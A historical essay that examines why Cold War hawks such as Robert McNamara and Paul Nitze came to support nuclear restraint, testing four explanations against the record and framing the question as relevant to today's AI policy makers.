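# Why national security hawks sometimes turn toward restraint, and what that predicts for AI

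## What counts as a turn, and four explanations for it

A national security hawk is someone who favours military strength and pressure over concessions when dealing with a rival state. During the Cold War, American hawks designed, paid for and commanded a nuclear arsenal large enough to destroy Soviet society. Some of them, including Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, and President Ronald Reagan, later argued for limiting that arsenal, and a few argued for abolishing it. Historians and political scientists disagree about why they changed their minds. The question matters today because some people who shape policy on artificial intelligence have recently come to support limits they used to resist, and it would be useful to know whether more will follow and whether the change will last.

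### Hawks, limits and the bomb

Restraint means accepting limits on one's own weapons or technology, by treaty or alone, even if it means giving up some competitive advantage. A country can do this without a treaty, for example by promising never to use nuclear weapons before the other side does (renouncing "first use"). Arms control is narrower, covering only limits that rivals agree on. Abolition means having no nuclear weapons.

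Arms control is very different from abolition, though people often confuse the two. A Cold War essay from Harvard's Belfer Center noted that even if both superpowers halved their arsenals, each would still have thousands of strategic warheads, enough to destroy the other's society. The world has since cut its arsenals by well over half. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye wrote that the total had fallen from some fifty thousand warheads to about thirteen thousand, which is still a great many. The difference matters a great deal to abolitionists. *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, which Nye and other Harvard scholars produced in the 1980s, angered them, according to Harvard Kennedy School.

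The usual case for keeping nuclear weapons is deterrence. *New Nuclear Age Beyond Deterrence* presents the argument that a state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack is unlikely to be conquered, because no enemy would accept its own annihilation in exchange. The weapons need to be able to survive because, if one side could destroy the other's missiles in a first strike, both would have a reason to shoot first in a crisis. Strategists therefore wanted missiles in hardened silos and in submarines, as Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian of science, explained in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). They used the term "strategic stability" for the condition in which neither side would strike first even under severe strain. On this reasoning, a good missile defence is dangerous, since it might leave the other side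 unable to retaliate and therefore tempted to fire early.

From 1960 to 2003, the American plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. An official briefed on it had to think about what the United States would do in a nuclear war if deterrence failed to prevent one.

Support for an arms control treaty does not by itself show restraint, because a hawk can back a treaty on the grounds that it hurts the other side more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes treaties meant to disarm, treaties meant to stabilise deterrence, and treaties meant to win an advantage by binding the rival more tightly than oneself. Between the world wars, the United States and Britain gained such an advantage through an arms control agreement that held Japan to six tons of warship for every ten of their own. A single agreement can serve all three purposes, and the Nixon administration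 sold the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, on more than one of them.

A turn is a documented move by a hawk from opposing a particular kind of restraint to supporting it. Guy Ziv's *Hawks to Doves* (2008), a study of Israeli leaders, similarly treats hawk and dove as two ends of a scale and places each leader on it issue by issue. Shimon Peres, who had built up Israel's arms industry and its nuclear programme, accepted territorial compromise in the late 1970s, favoured talks with the Palestine Liberation Organization by the late 1980s, and publicly endorsed a Palestinian state by 1997. Whether he had turned by 1985 therefore depends on the issue.

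### Belief, position and disclosure

Three different events can produce the same newspaper headline. A person may change their beliefs, take a new public position without changing their beliefs, or publish a doubt they had held for years.

Jack Levy (1994), in *Learning and foreign policy*, used "learning" only for the first of these, a change in beliefs, or in how confidently someone holds them, that comes from observing and interpreting experience. The belief can be about cause and effect ("missile defences provoke more missiles") or the state of the world ("the Soviet leadership is frightened of us"). Public statements are poor evidence that either kind of belief has changed. Philip Tetlock (1991), in *Learning in U.S. and Soviet Foreign Policy*, judged that shifts in them more often reflect changed "impression management goals and tactics" than changed thinking.

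Actions are better evidence of a turn than words, but they can also be ambiguous. Ariel Sharon, who had arguably pushed settlements harder than any other Israeli politician, pulled every Israeli settler and soldier out of Gaza in 2005. A year later Ziv interviewed people close to Israeli politics and got opposite answers: one thought Sharon had changed sides, and another thought the withdrawal was a tactic for keeping the West Bank. By then Sharon had suffered a stroke and could not explain his motives. Telling a real change of mind from a tactic usually requires diaries, memoranda and the testimony of colleagues, which are often missing.

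### Four explanations

*New information.* The simplest explanation is that the hawk learned something new. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) quotes Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who advised presidents on science and had been staff director of the Gaither study, a government inquiry of the late 1950s into defence against nuclear attack. Wiesner wrote that the study's conclusions convinced him that no defence effort of any size could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war so long as the Soviet Union tried to match it. He then moved to working on disarmament. The account is plausible, but it is Wiesner's own, and he published it in 1965, years after the event. The psychological research that Ziv reviews is another reason for caution. It finds that beliefs rarely give way to new information, because people tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe, discount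 the rest, and adjust too little when they do adjust.

*Personal exposure.* Vivid first-hand contact with a danger, such as a war plan briefing, an exercise or a crisis, may persuade someone whom a report would not. One mechanism is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. An official can leave a briefing with no new facts but a much higher sense of the risk. Dan Reiter, in *Crucible of Beliefs*, found that first-hand experience of major events such as wars predicted states' choices about alliances better than the level of threat did. His finding is about states, so it applies only loosely to a single general or president. Exposure also often fails to change people's views. Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, in *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*, asks why leaders on both sides learned so little about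 the need for a settlement from four Arab–Israeli wars, but a good deal from the fifth, in 1973. There are several possible answers, but no agreement on which is right.

One explanation is that the official has left office. An official who doubts the policy has reasons to keep quiet, and most of them end with the job. Lloyd Etheredge, whom Levy cites, thought the American government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, its botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, partly because subordinates took a personal risk by telling the truth. Retirement removes that risk, so former officials can voice doubts they already had. It also brings free time and new company, which can change their beliefs.

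One explanation is *coalition incentives*. Allies, voters, colleagues and funders reward some positions and punish others. This usually keeps hawks from changing position, because a leader who reverses course must explain why to a public that never saw the evidence. But the incentives can change, for example when a party needs a treaty before an election or a senator wants a weapons programme in exchange for a vote.

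Each explanation, if it did the main work in a given case, should leave different traces.

| Explanation | Timing | Private records | Scope of the new view | Durability | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Soon after the evidence arrives, in office or out | Notes that cite the evidence and reason from it | Only what the evidence bears on | Lasts until better evidence comes | The person knew the facts for years before moving |
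| Personal exposure | Soon after a briefing, exercise or crisis | Alarm in diaries or letters of the time | Wide: nuclear war itself more than any one weapon | Uncertain; may fade with the memory | The view is older than the event, or the alarm first appears in a memoir |
| Leaving office | After resignation or retirement | Doubts on paper while still in office, if the belief is old | Wider than anything the person backed in power | Lasts outside government; shrinks on a return | A public change, at some cost, while still in power |
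| Coalition incentives | After a change in what voters, party, employer or funders want | Old beliefs intact, or talk of political gain | As far as allies want and no further | Reverses when the rewards do | The person keeps the view after allies punish it |

More than one row can be true of the same person, because the rows can explain different things. Suppose an official reads an alarming study in 1962, says nothing, retires in 1968 and calls for deep cuts in 1970. The study may explain why the official came to favor cuts, and retirement may explain why nobody heard about it until 1970. Asking which one "really" caused the turn confuses these two questions. The leaving-office row also needs care, because a retired official who seems free to speak at last may only have changed coalitions. Retired officials still have an audience, and perhaps a foundation paying for their office.

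### New means, new goals

Some turns go deeper than others. Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, distinguished simple learning, in which new information changes a person's means but not their goals, from complex learning, in which a conflict among the person's values leads them to change their goals as well. An official who gives up on missile defence because it would provoke a larger Soviet force has changed only the means, since the goal is still a secure American deterrent. An official who decides that no country should rest its safety on threatening to kill millions has changed the goal. Nye examined five parts of the nuclear relationship, including the weapons' destructive power, the problem of controlling them and their spread to other countries, and found different degrees of learning in each.

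The distinction matters for prediction. Simple learning is more common than fundamental learning, which Tetlock thought was so hard that governments manage it, if at all, only along with a large change of personnel. Simple learning should also be easier to undo. A hawk who accepts a limit because it serves an old goal can drop it without being inconsistent if a new technology or a new estimate of the rival makes the limit look foolish.

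Levy warned that a change in policy doesn't by itself show a change in belief. A state may change its policy because circumstances abroad have changed, new leaders have come in, coalitions at home have shifted, or individuals have changed their minds, and only the last is learning. A leader's beliefs can also change without changing policy. Bar-Siman-Tov, following Levy, explains that the leader must first conclude that the new belief calls for a new policy, be willing and able to overcome the obstacles, and find institutional support. Learning doesn't always mean changing one's mind or improving, since people can learn from experience that they were right all along, and they learn false lessons as readily as true ones. Tetlock added that observers' own politics can affect what they count as learning. Readers who like arms control, for example, will be quick to call a move toward it learning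 but attribute a move away from it to politics.

### Where the arguments came from

No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience of one to learn from. Adler argued that their expectations therefore came from theory, supplied by an "epistemic community", a network of experts with recognised authority in a field who share beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence, values and a policy project. Its members were American physicists, economists and strategists, many of them at universities, at the RAND Corporation (a research institute that worked for the Air Force) or on the president's science committee. In the 1950s and early 1960s they developed the idea that rivals could make deterrence safer by limiting weapons together. The American government then chose that idea as its basis for negotiation. The idea spread to Soviet experts and officials, and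 in 1972 the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty.

The community was several factions with common opponents. Some of its scientists preferred disarmament and accepted arms control as a temporary measure. This matters for judging individuals, because an official can support an idea the government has already adopted without having changed their mind. The experts had supplied an argument, which looks like new information. They had also changed the incentives by making the position respectable, so a hawk took less risk by backing arms control in 1972 than in 1957.

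Wilson (2025) argues in *Strange Stability* that this whole story is too kind to the experts. He made two main charges in his interview with the Harvard Gazette. The first was that the theory of strategic stability cannot have been the source of the policy, because American strategists were already talking about protecting their retaliatory weapons before they talked about strategic stability. He said they then applied the theory flexibly, often to justify what they wanted for other reasons. The second was that the scientists were not independent, because they represented weapons contractors and other institutions of the national security state, and that they always argued for more research and development. Matias (2026), in an essay on Wilson's book that is also titled *Strange Stability*, highlights the book's phrase for the resulting bargain, "development without deployment".

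Disarmament was the alternative, and Wilson says the arms controllers spent enormous energy arguing against it. They said that nobody could verify it or erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb, so the first country to rearm would gain a decisive edge. Wilson observes that this argument was very convenient for the organisations they represented.

The argument was convenient, but it may still be sound, and the worry about rearmament is reasonable. The order of events also supports Wilson's case less than he needs. Strategists may have adopted stability theory to defend a policy they already had, and still found a decade later that it counted against missile defences some of their colleagues wanted to build. The 1972 treaty did limit those defences. Wilson's objection is stronger on the question of how much a turn is worth. A hawk who comes to favour arms control may have accepted a limit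 on deploying one weapon while protecting the budget for its successor. It is therefore useful to ask what any convert was prepared to give up, and whether it was theirs or somebody else's. Wilson's hunch is that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this type.

### The trouble with studying only converts

Interviewing only the hawks who turned toward restraint can't show how well an experience predicts a turn. Suppose ten retired generals call for deep nuclear cuts, and all ten remember a terrifying briefing on the SIOP. Suppose also that two hundred other generals sat through the same briefing and went on wanting more missiles. The briefing may still have helped change the ten generals' minds, but it is nearly useless for predicting who will turn.

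Political scientists call this selection bias, or selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. Such cases can still show that a cause isn't necessary, as when a hawk turned without any frightening briefing. Showing that a briefing isn't sufficient requires finding someone who had one and did not turn.

Ziv built the Israeli study around that comparison. Menachem Begin and Yitzhak Shamir lived through the same wars, elections and shifts in the regional balance as Peres and Yitzhak Rabin but remained hawks, so events cannot be the whole explanation. Ziv attributes the difference to personality, arguing that Peres was more open to unwelcome information and saw more sides to a problem. To avoid circular reasoning, Ziv tried to measure those traits from statements on subjects other than the Palestinian question. But many of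 the character assessments came from interviews held long after everyone knew who had become a dove, and that knowledge probably influenced them.

The surviving evidence makes the bias worse. Converts write memoirs and give speeches about their conversion, while officials whose views never changed have no such story to publish. Officials who changed their minds and never told anyone look in the archives just like hawks who never wavered. Some officials also turn the other way. President Jimmy Carter came to office hoping for better relations with Moscow and took a much harder line after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. A list of hawks who softened leaves out people like Carter, so it can make experience seem to lead naturally to restraint.

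## Robert McNamara: doubts held in office and published later

Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson from 1961 to 1968, oversaw a huge build-up of American nuclear missiles. In 1983 he wrote that during those years he had privately urged both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. The main evidence for this is his own account. If it is accurate, he already opposed first use while in office and said so publicly only after he left. If not, he changed his mind later, at a date he never gave.

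### The war plan and "no cities"

McNamara came to the Pentagon from business and had to learn nuclear strategy on the job. He told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that three men from RAND had tutored him, so he learned the theory directly from the expert community Adler described.

The military had prepared the first SIOP in 1960, shortly before McNamara arrived. The National Security Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified records, found that the plan assigned three 80-kiloton weapons to a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, which a single 20-kiloton bomb had devastated in 1945. The plan was expected to kill an estimated 108 million Soviets, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Poles, according to the Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). President Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him, and McNamara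 soon complained of the "fantastic" fallout it would produce. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan* (1961), the script for Kennedy's briefing in September 1961, described the plan as the "optimum employment" of American atomic forces.

The plan clearly alarmed McNamara, but he responded by asking for a better one. In May 1962 he told NATO ministers in Athens that a nuclear war should be fought, as far as possible, like a conventional one, against military targets. He made the idea public that June in his "No Cities" speech at the University of Michigan, saying the goal should be "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian ..." (McNamara, 1962). The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities, which would give Moscow a reason to spare American ones. Later that month officers briefed him on a revised war plan.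 His aides had told him beforehand that the planners had followed his guidance, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's documentary record.

The doctrine was poorly received. Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power* (1993) recounts McNamara explaining that if both sides avoided cities, 25 million Americans would die in an all-out attack instead of 75 million, and calling the lower figure "preferable". In 1966 the Joint Chiefs' staff compiled his statements into a paper, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*. The staff knew of no Soviet response to the offer and could not see how anyone under attack would tell a strike on bases from a strike on cities. They judged that he had by then "outwardly fallen back" from the idea.

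McNamara now emphasized assured destruction, which he defined in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. This was in a sense more brutal than "no cities", but it gave the build-up a stopping point. Under "no cities", every new Soviet missile was a new target and so a reason to buy another American missile, whereas assured destruction required only enough surviving weapons to wreck Soviet society. McNamara calculated that 400 of the 2,200 or more weapons on alert would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

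### From doubling the force to "action-reaction"

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. McNamara later told the film-maker Errol Morris that he had been Kennedy's main ally in keeping the country out of war. The journalist Fred Kaplan, quoted by History News Network, called McNamara's recollection of the crisis a "self-serving travesty". After the first two days of meetings, McNamara had argued more and more firmly for bombing the missile sites and then invading the island.

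McNamara still wanted more weapons after the crisis. On 5 December, less than six weeks after it ended, he advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it". Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, quotes a tape of the conversation in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

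By 1966 McNamara had changed his mind about buying more weapons. He said that a country can reach a point where more military hardware no longer makes it more secure, and that the United States had reached it. Spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion in fiscal 1962 to $5.1 billion in fiscal 1967, while the whole defence budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The Joint Chiefs' staff suspected that the Vietnam War accounted for some of this. McNamara had also concluded that the Soviet Union could cancel out any American effort to limit the damage of an attack, and could do so for substantially less money than the United States spent.

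That calculation was a strong argument against missile defence. According to the Office of the Historian, McNamara told Johnson that deploying the proposed Nike-X system was wrong, even though Congress might "crucify" him for opposing it. In June 1967 he made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The National Security Archive (2021) reports that Kosygin was bemused. It also quotes McNamara as saying that month that both countries were following an "insane road".

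McNamara lost the argument over missile defence at home. On 18 September 1967, in San Francisco, he announced a limited system, supposedly against China, in a speech that also criticised the arms race. He said that whatever either side intended, its build-up, or even the prospect of one, would "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". A heavy American defence, he argued, would therefore lead the Soviets to add enough offensive missiles to defeat it (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

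This is the best documented turn of McNamara's career, and he made it in office. He seems to have been responding to new information, because he reasoned from estimates of cost and damage and concluded no more than they supported. In Nye's terms this was simple learning, since his goal was still a secure deterrent. Coalition incentives worked against the turn, and on missile defence they prevailed. How far he turned is less certain. He wanted to double the force in 1962 and stop expanding it in 1967, and he may have wanted to stop partly because he already had the force he wanted.

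### The case against first use

McNamara left the Pentagon in 1968 and ran the World Bank until mid-1981. In spring 1982 he published "Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance" in *Foreign Affairs* with McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser; George Kennan, a former ambassador to Moscow; and Gerard Smith, who had led the American side in the first strategic arms talks. Since 1949 NATO had relied on American readiness to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe with conventional forces. The four asked the alliance to study giving up its reliance on first use.

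Their central claim was that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to think that a nuclear war, once begun on even the smallest scale, would stay small. The only clear firebreak was therefore the one between conventional and nuclear weapons, and NATO was planning to cross it. They also thought that NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first was becoming less believable as the danger grew. Giving up that threat would require stronger conventional forces, which they believed the allies could afford, though they admitted that "literally no one" knew what was needed. West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons of its own and bordered the Soviet bloc, would still have an American promise to retaliate for a nuclear attack.

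The proposal fell far short of abolition. The four wrote that "large, varied, and survivable nuclear forces" would still be necessary unless both sides made very large cuts, and they rejected a unilateral move to a minimum force of tens or hundreds of missiles. McNamara went further in *Military Role of Nuclear Weapons* (1983), which he wrote alone. He argued that nuclear weapons served no military purpose, and he disclosed the private advice.

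McNamara published nothing like this in the thirteen years after he left the Pentagon, then did so within a year of leaving the World Bank, so the timing fits the leaving-office explanation only if the office is the bank. The head of an international lender has good reason to stay out of a quarrel over NATO strategy. But the audience had changed too. An essay in The New York Review of Books described "no-first-use" and "the freeze" (a halt to the arms race) as slogans of a growing antinuclear movement. The essayist, who was sceptical of the proposal, thought no-first-use owed its prominence mostly to the four men who proposed it, so they were leading the movement on this point at least as much as following it. They also did not write like campaigners. Bundy and McNamara sent President Reagan an advance copy, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)*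 (2021), with a letter offering their help and stressing that they were criticising no particular administration.

### Did he give the advice?

*In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995) repeats McNamara's claim that, in long private conversations in the early 1960s, he recommended to Kennedy and then Johnson, "without qualification", that they never initiate the use of nuclear weapons. He wrote that he believed both had accepted the recommendation, but that none of them could discuss it publicly "because it was contrary to established NATO policy".

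McNamara had a convincing reason to stay silent in office. The threat to use nuclear weapons first could deter Moscow and reassure West Germany only if they believed it, and a leak would have made it less credible. In December 1963, less than a month after Kennedy's assassination, McNamara assured NATO ministers that Johnson had "unambiguously reaffirmed" the American commitment, as David Coleman recounts in *Robert McNamara's Report to NATO in December 1963*. If McNamara's later account is right, he was vouching for an alliance strategy whose central threat he had advised Kennedy never to carry out, and he would give Johnson the same advice. But this reason doesn't explain his silence after 1968, because first use was still NATO policy when he attacked it in print in 1982.

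Contemporary documents support McNamara's account only indirectly. The conversations were private, and he described them only after both presidents had died. The Joint Chiefs' 1966 paper can't settle the matter, because the staff worked from official statements, where such advice would never have appeared. The paper did record his view that the United States could not keep its own deaths below some tens of millions even if it struck first, which would be an excellent reason not to start a nuclear war. The missile defence episode also supports his account a little, since he gave a president unwelcome advice in private and then announced the opposite policy in public.

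The most awkward evidence is a White House tape from May 1963, about three months before the United States signed the treaty banning most nuclear tests. Kennedy and his aides were discussing what to do if China attacked India again. According to the Deseret News article *JFK considered nuclear arms to defend India*, McNamara said that defending India against any large Chinese attack would require American nuclear weapons, and that using them would be better than sending large numbers of American troops. China had not yet tested a bomb, so the United States would have been the first to use nuclear weapons in such a war.

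McNamara may have been spelling out General Taylor's view, since the longer quotation in Rediff, an Indian news site, begins with him saying "I think General Taylor is implying". Stephen Cohen, a South Asia specialist at the Brookings Institution, guessed that the aides mentioned nuclear weapons to make defending India look like too great a burden to take on. When reporters asked McNamara about the tape in 2005, he couldn't remember the conversation but called it "probably correct". Even if he was only describing Taylor's view, he was talking to one of the two presidents he says he had advised never to use nuclear weapons first, under any circumstances, and he raises no objection to first use on the tape.

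A smaller problem is that the 1982 article says McNamara and his co-authors had each "been coming to hold new views" on the subject, which is odd if McNamara had held his for twenty years. The text was joint, and he may have meant that only asking NATO to announce the policy was new. But his account of the missile crisis shows that he could remember himself as more dovish than he was, and he may have done so here too. He was probably very reluctant to use nuclear weapons first, and may well have told both presidents so, but the absolute rule in his memoir is harder to believe.

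If McNamara's account is accurate, he was never a hawk on the first use of nuclear weapons, so he had nothing to turn from on that issue. The same can't be said of his views on invading Cuba, or on the size of the arsenal, where he was plainly a hawk in 1962. Like Peres, he has to be classified issue by issue. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term "retirement syndrome" for officials turning against nuclear weapons after leaving power. On McNamara's account, the term would describe only when he published his doubts. Private doubt is also a poor guide to policy. McNamara acknowledged in 2005 that the United States had never adopted a no-first-use policy, either during his seven years as secretary or afterwards.

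### What he learned in Havana

In January 1992 American, Soviet and Cuban veterans of the missile crisis met in Havana. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, revealed that it had included short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. McNamara was so upset that he thought he was hearing a bad translation, according to a participant's account on History News Network. He asked Fidel Castro whether he had known about the warheads, whether he would have recommended using them, and what he thought would then have happened to Cuba.

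Soviet documents later confirmed the main point. The National Security Archive (2013) counted 98 tactical warheads: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. American analysts had photographed the rockets' launchers during the crisis but discounted the chance that the rockets had nuclear warheads. The last of the 98 left Cuba on 1 December 1962, four days before McNamara told Kennedy to double the strategic force.

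Historians still disagree about whether Soviet commanders in Cuba could have fired their tactical nuclear weapons without asking Moscow. Gribkov said they had oral permission to fire if the Americans landed. The defence minister never signed the written order, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval. Mark Kramer, a scholar at Brown University, argued in The New York Review of Books that Gribkov's American listeners had read far too much into his testimony. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had heard Gribkov in Havana, replied with a Soviet staff document that allowed the commander to decide for himself whether to fire if he lost contact with Moscow. More recently, Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok called it doubtful that the troops had such authority, in an essay excerpted in Current (2023). The National Security Archive nevertheless concluded that the troops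 would very likely have fired if the Americans landed, since they had the means and seem to have expected to.

The disclosure came too late to explain the 1967 speech, the 1982 article or any advice to Kennedy and Johnson. It could, however, change McNamara's estimate of how close the world had come to nuclear war, and of his own part in it, since he had argued for the invasion that might have set the weapons off. He drew the lesson publicly that same year in *One minute to doomsday* (1992), which blamed the crisis on misjudgements by both sides and argued for putting the avoidance of crises first.

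The Havana meeting may also have helped move him from no first use towards abolition. McNamara (2005), in *Apocalypse Soon*, called American nuclear policy "immoral, illegal, militarily unnecessary, and dreadfully dangerous" and urged the elimination, or near elimination, of all nuclear weapons. In 1982 he had still wanted a large arsenal, though he and his co-authors had tied it to "the conditions of the 1980s". The Soviet Union had dissolved only weeks before the Havana meeting, so the two causes are hard to separate. Much of the alarm in the 2005 article also comes from facts he had known in office. He describes two arrangements that dated from his time as secretary. A commander in Omaha had to answer a special telephone by the third ring, and a president had perhaps twenty minutes to decide whether to launch.

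## Paul Nitze: the same theory, different conclusions

Paul Nitze worked under McNamara at the Pentagon in the 1960s and took part in the same deliberations over Cuba, but he drew a different lesson from the crisis. He believed the Soviets had backed down because the United States had far more nuclear strength, and McNamara's later denials exasperated him. He spent the next 25 years trying to stop Moscow from gaining the same advantage over Washington, both by negotiating arms treaties and by attacking them. Then in October 1999, aged 92, he wrote in the New York Times that the United States should unilaterally give up its nuclear weapons.

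Nitze judged treaties by much the same theory throughout, and he changed his conclusions when he thought the military facts had changed. That theory explains much of what looks like a complete reversal, although it doesn't fully explain his position in 1999.

### Who backs down in a crisis

In early 1950 Nitze, then at the State Department, oversaw the drafting of NSC-68, a seventy-page strategy paper that made the case for much higher defence spending. President Truman did not approve it when he received it that April. He signed off only after the Korean War broke out in June, and then tripled the next year's defence budget, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze by James Graham Wilson. (This Wilson is a State Department historian, not the Benjamin Wilson who wrote *Strange Stability*.)

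Nitze had by then seen the effects of atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he visited in 1945. In 1988 he told his publisher that he had first formed his goal of an arms agreement there. Even if that is true, he pressed for the hydrogen bomb and produced NSC-68 in the five years after the visit, so personal exposure explains little about him.

The theory behind his later positions appears most fully in an article he published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 and in the speeches that followed. It runs roughly like this:

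1. In a crisis, leaders on each side ask who would come off worse if it turned into a nuclear war.
2. Those who expect to come off worse back down, and those who expect to come off better take more risks. The weapons therefore shape politics even if nobody fires them.
3. What matters is the forces each side would have left after attacking the other's weapons, which can differ greatly from the numbers on paper.
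4. A treaty is good if it moves both sides towards a balance in which neither would gain by striking first. It is bad if it preserves the rival's lead.
5. A treaty also affects the balance through Congress. If Americans think the arms race is over, Congress will stop paying for new weapons, and Moscow will have no reason to give anything up in the next round.

His main worry was a situation that Carter's White House came to call the "Nitze scenario". Soviet missiles destroy most American land-based missiles but spare American cities. The president can still hit Soviet cities with missiles from submarines, but the Soviets would then destroy American cities in return, so the president gives in. Nitze thought such an attack very unlikely, but he was more concerned that Soviet leaders, knowing how one would end, would push harder in places like the Middle East.

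This is why he cared so much about "throw-weight", the total payload a missile force can launch. Both superpowers were learning to put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target (a MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). A bigger missile could carry more warheads, and the Soviet SS-9 was about 32 metres long, while the American Minuteman III was about 18. Satellites couldn't count the warheads inside a nose cone, and Nitze was certain that technicians could swap them in six hours, but neither side could hide throw-weight this way.

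The argument depends most on step 2, which has the least evidence behind it. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom James Wilson quotes, replied in 1980 that fear of devastation makes deterrence fairly easy. Having more missiles left after a duel is politically useful only if the winner's own cities survive, and the loser's submarines could still destroy those cities. Cuba is also weak evidence because, as Wilson points out, American superiority did not stop Khrushchev from putting missiles there in the first place.

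Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, objected to step 1. In 1977 Nitze told him that a war killing 100 million Soviets and 70 million Americans was distinctly different from one with the figures reversed, and that American leaders would act differently in the two cases. Brown doubted that anyone could tell one catastrophe from the other, or estimate the deaths nearly that precisely.

### From SALT I to the campaign against SALT II

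Nitze joined the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969 as the Pentagon's representative. Earlier that year he had lobbied for Safeguard, a missile defence system, partly to give American negotiators something to trade away. He wanted a permanent treaty that would cut the large Soviet missiles. President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted a deal before the 1972 election.

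They got two deals. Nitze thought the ABM Treaty worthwhile. The Soviets already had a defence around Moscow and might have built more, whereas Congress would never have paid to put nuclear-tipped interceptors around American cities, so the treaty limited something only one side was likely to build. The other deal, a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles known as SALT I, left the heavy Soviet missiles in place. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from an oral history archive of American diplomats, says only that Nitze supported SALT I. He did testify for it, but grudgingly, according to James Wilson. Nitze's complaint about the rush was fair, since Nixon and Kissinger closed the deals in Moscow while members of their own delegation waited in Helsinki, according to Arms Control Wonk.

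Nitze resigned from the SALT II talks in mid-1974, blaming the Watergate scandal. James Wilson calls this explanation "not altogether true", since Nitze kept working for Nixon long after the scandal broke. Earlier that year, Nitze had also accepted a senior Pentagon post, but the White House withdrew it at Senator Barry Goldwater's request. Meanwhile, his superiors kept ignoring his advice on throw-weight.

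Out of office, Nitze tried to persuade Jimmy Carter, the Democratic presidential candidate, at a briefing with other advisers in Plains, Georgia, in July 1976. He cited a calculation that by the mid-1980s American forces retaliating after a Soviet first strike could kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. McNamara had estimated that just 400 weapons could kill over a third. Others at the meeting objected that Nitze was presenting a worst case, based on questionable assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

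That year he also served on Team B, a panel of outside experts whom the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed to reassess the agency's raw intelligence on the Soviet Union. The panel reached far more alarming conclusions than the government's analysts had, and someone leaked its findings to the press shortly after Carter won the election. Nitze then became a leading voice of the Committee on the Present Danger, a bipartisan group of national security veterans who campaigned for higher defence spending and against SALT II.

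Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It gave both sides equal numbers of launchers, but Nitze objected that it let the Soviets keep about three hundred very large missiles when the Americans had none. He calculated that the Soviets could soon destroy 90 per cent of American land-based missiles with a third of their own multiple-warhead missiles. The treaty would expire at the end of 1985, when he expected the balance to be at its worst. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, asked him whether the limit of ten warheads on each of the largest Soviet missiles, the SS-18s, was at least useful. Nitze said it wasn't, because the Soviets probably wouldn't load more than ten before 1985 anyway.

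He sent his figures to wavering senators, who couldn't check them because they weren't allowed to see the SIOP. Nitze hadn't seen the latest version either. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter's administration withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Nitze regarded the invasion as the kind of risk his theory predicted. James Wilson thinks Brezhnev more likely acted because he feared that a government friendly to Washington would take power on the Soviet border, in which case Nitze's best piece of evidence doesn't support his theory.

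### How much of it was spite?

A memorandum from the transition had listed Nitze among ten candidates for senior national security posts, and he was one of only two to whom Carter gave no job. Brown later recalled that he had suggested Nitze for a high Pentagon position and that Carter had refused because of the meeting in Plains. Nitze then went to the Senate and harshly attacked Paul Warnke, a former friend and subordinate whom Carter had chosen to negotiate SALT II. Answering a senator's question, he implied that he was a better American than Warnke, though he later said he had misheard the question.

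James Wilson writes that "part of Nitze's motivation was spite", and he is surely right. A review of Nitze's memoir in The New York Review of Books notes that Nitze had long been harshest about the administrations that left him out, and concludes that he mainly wanted power in national security affairs.

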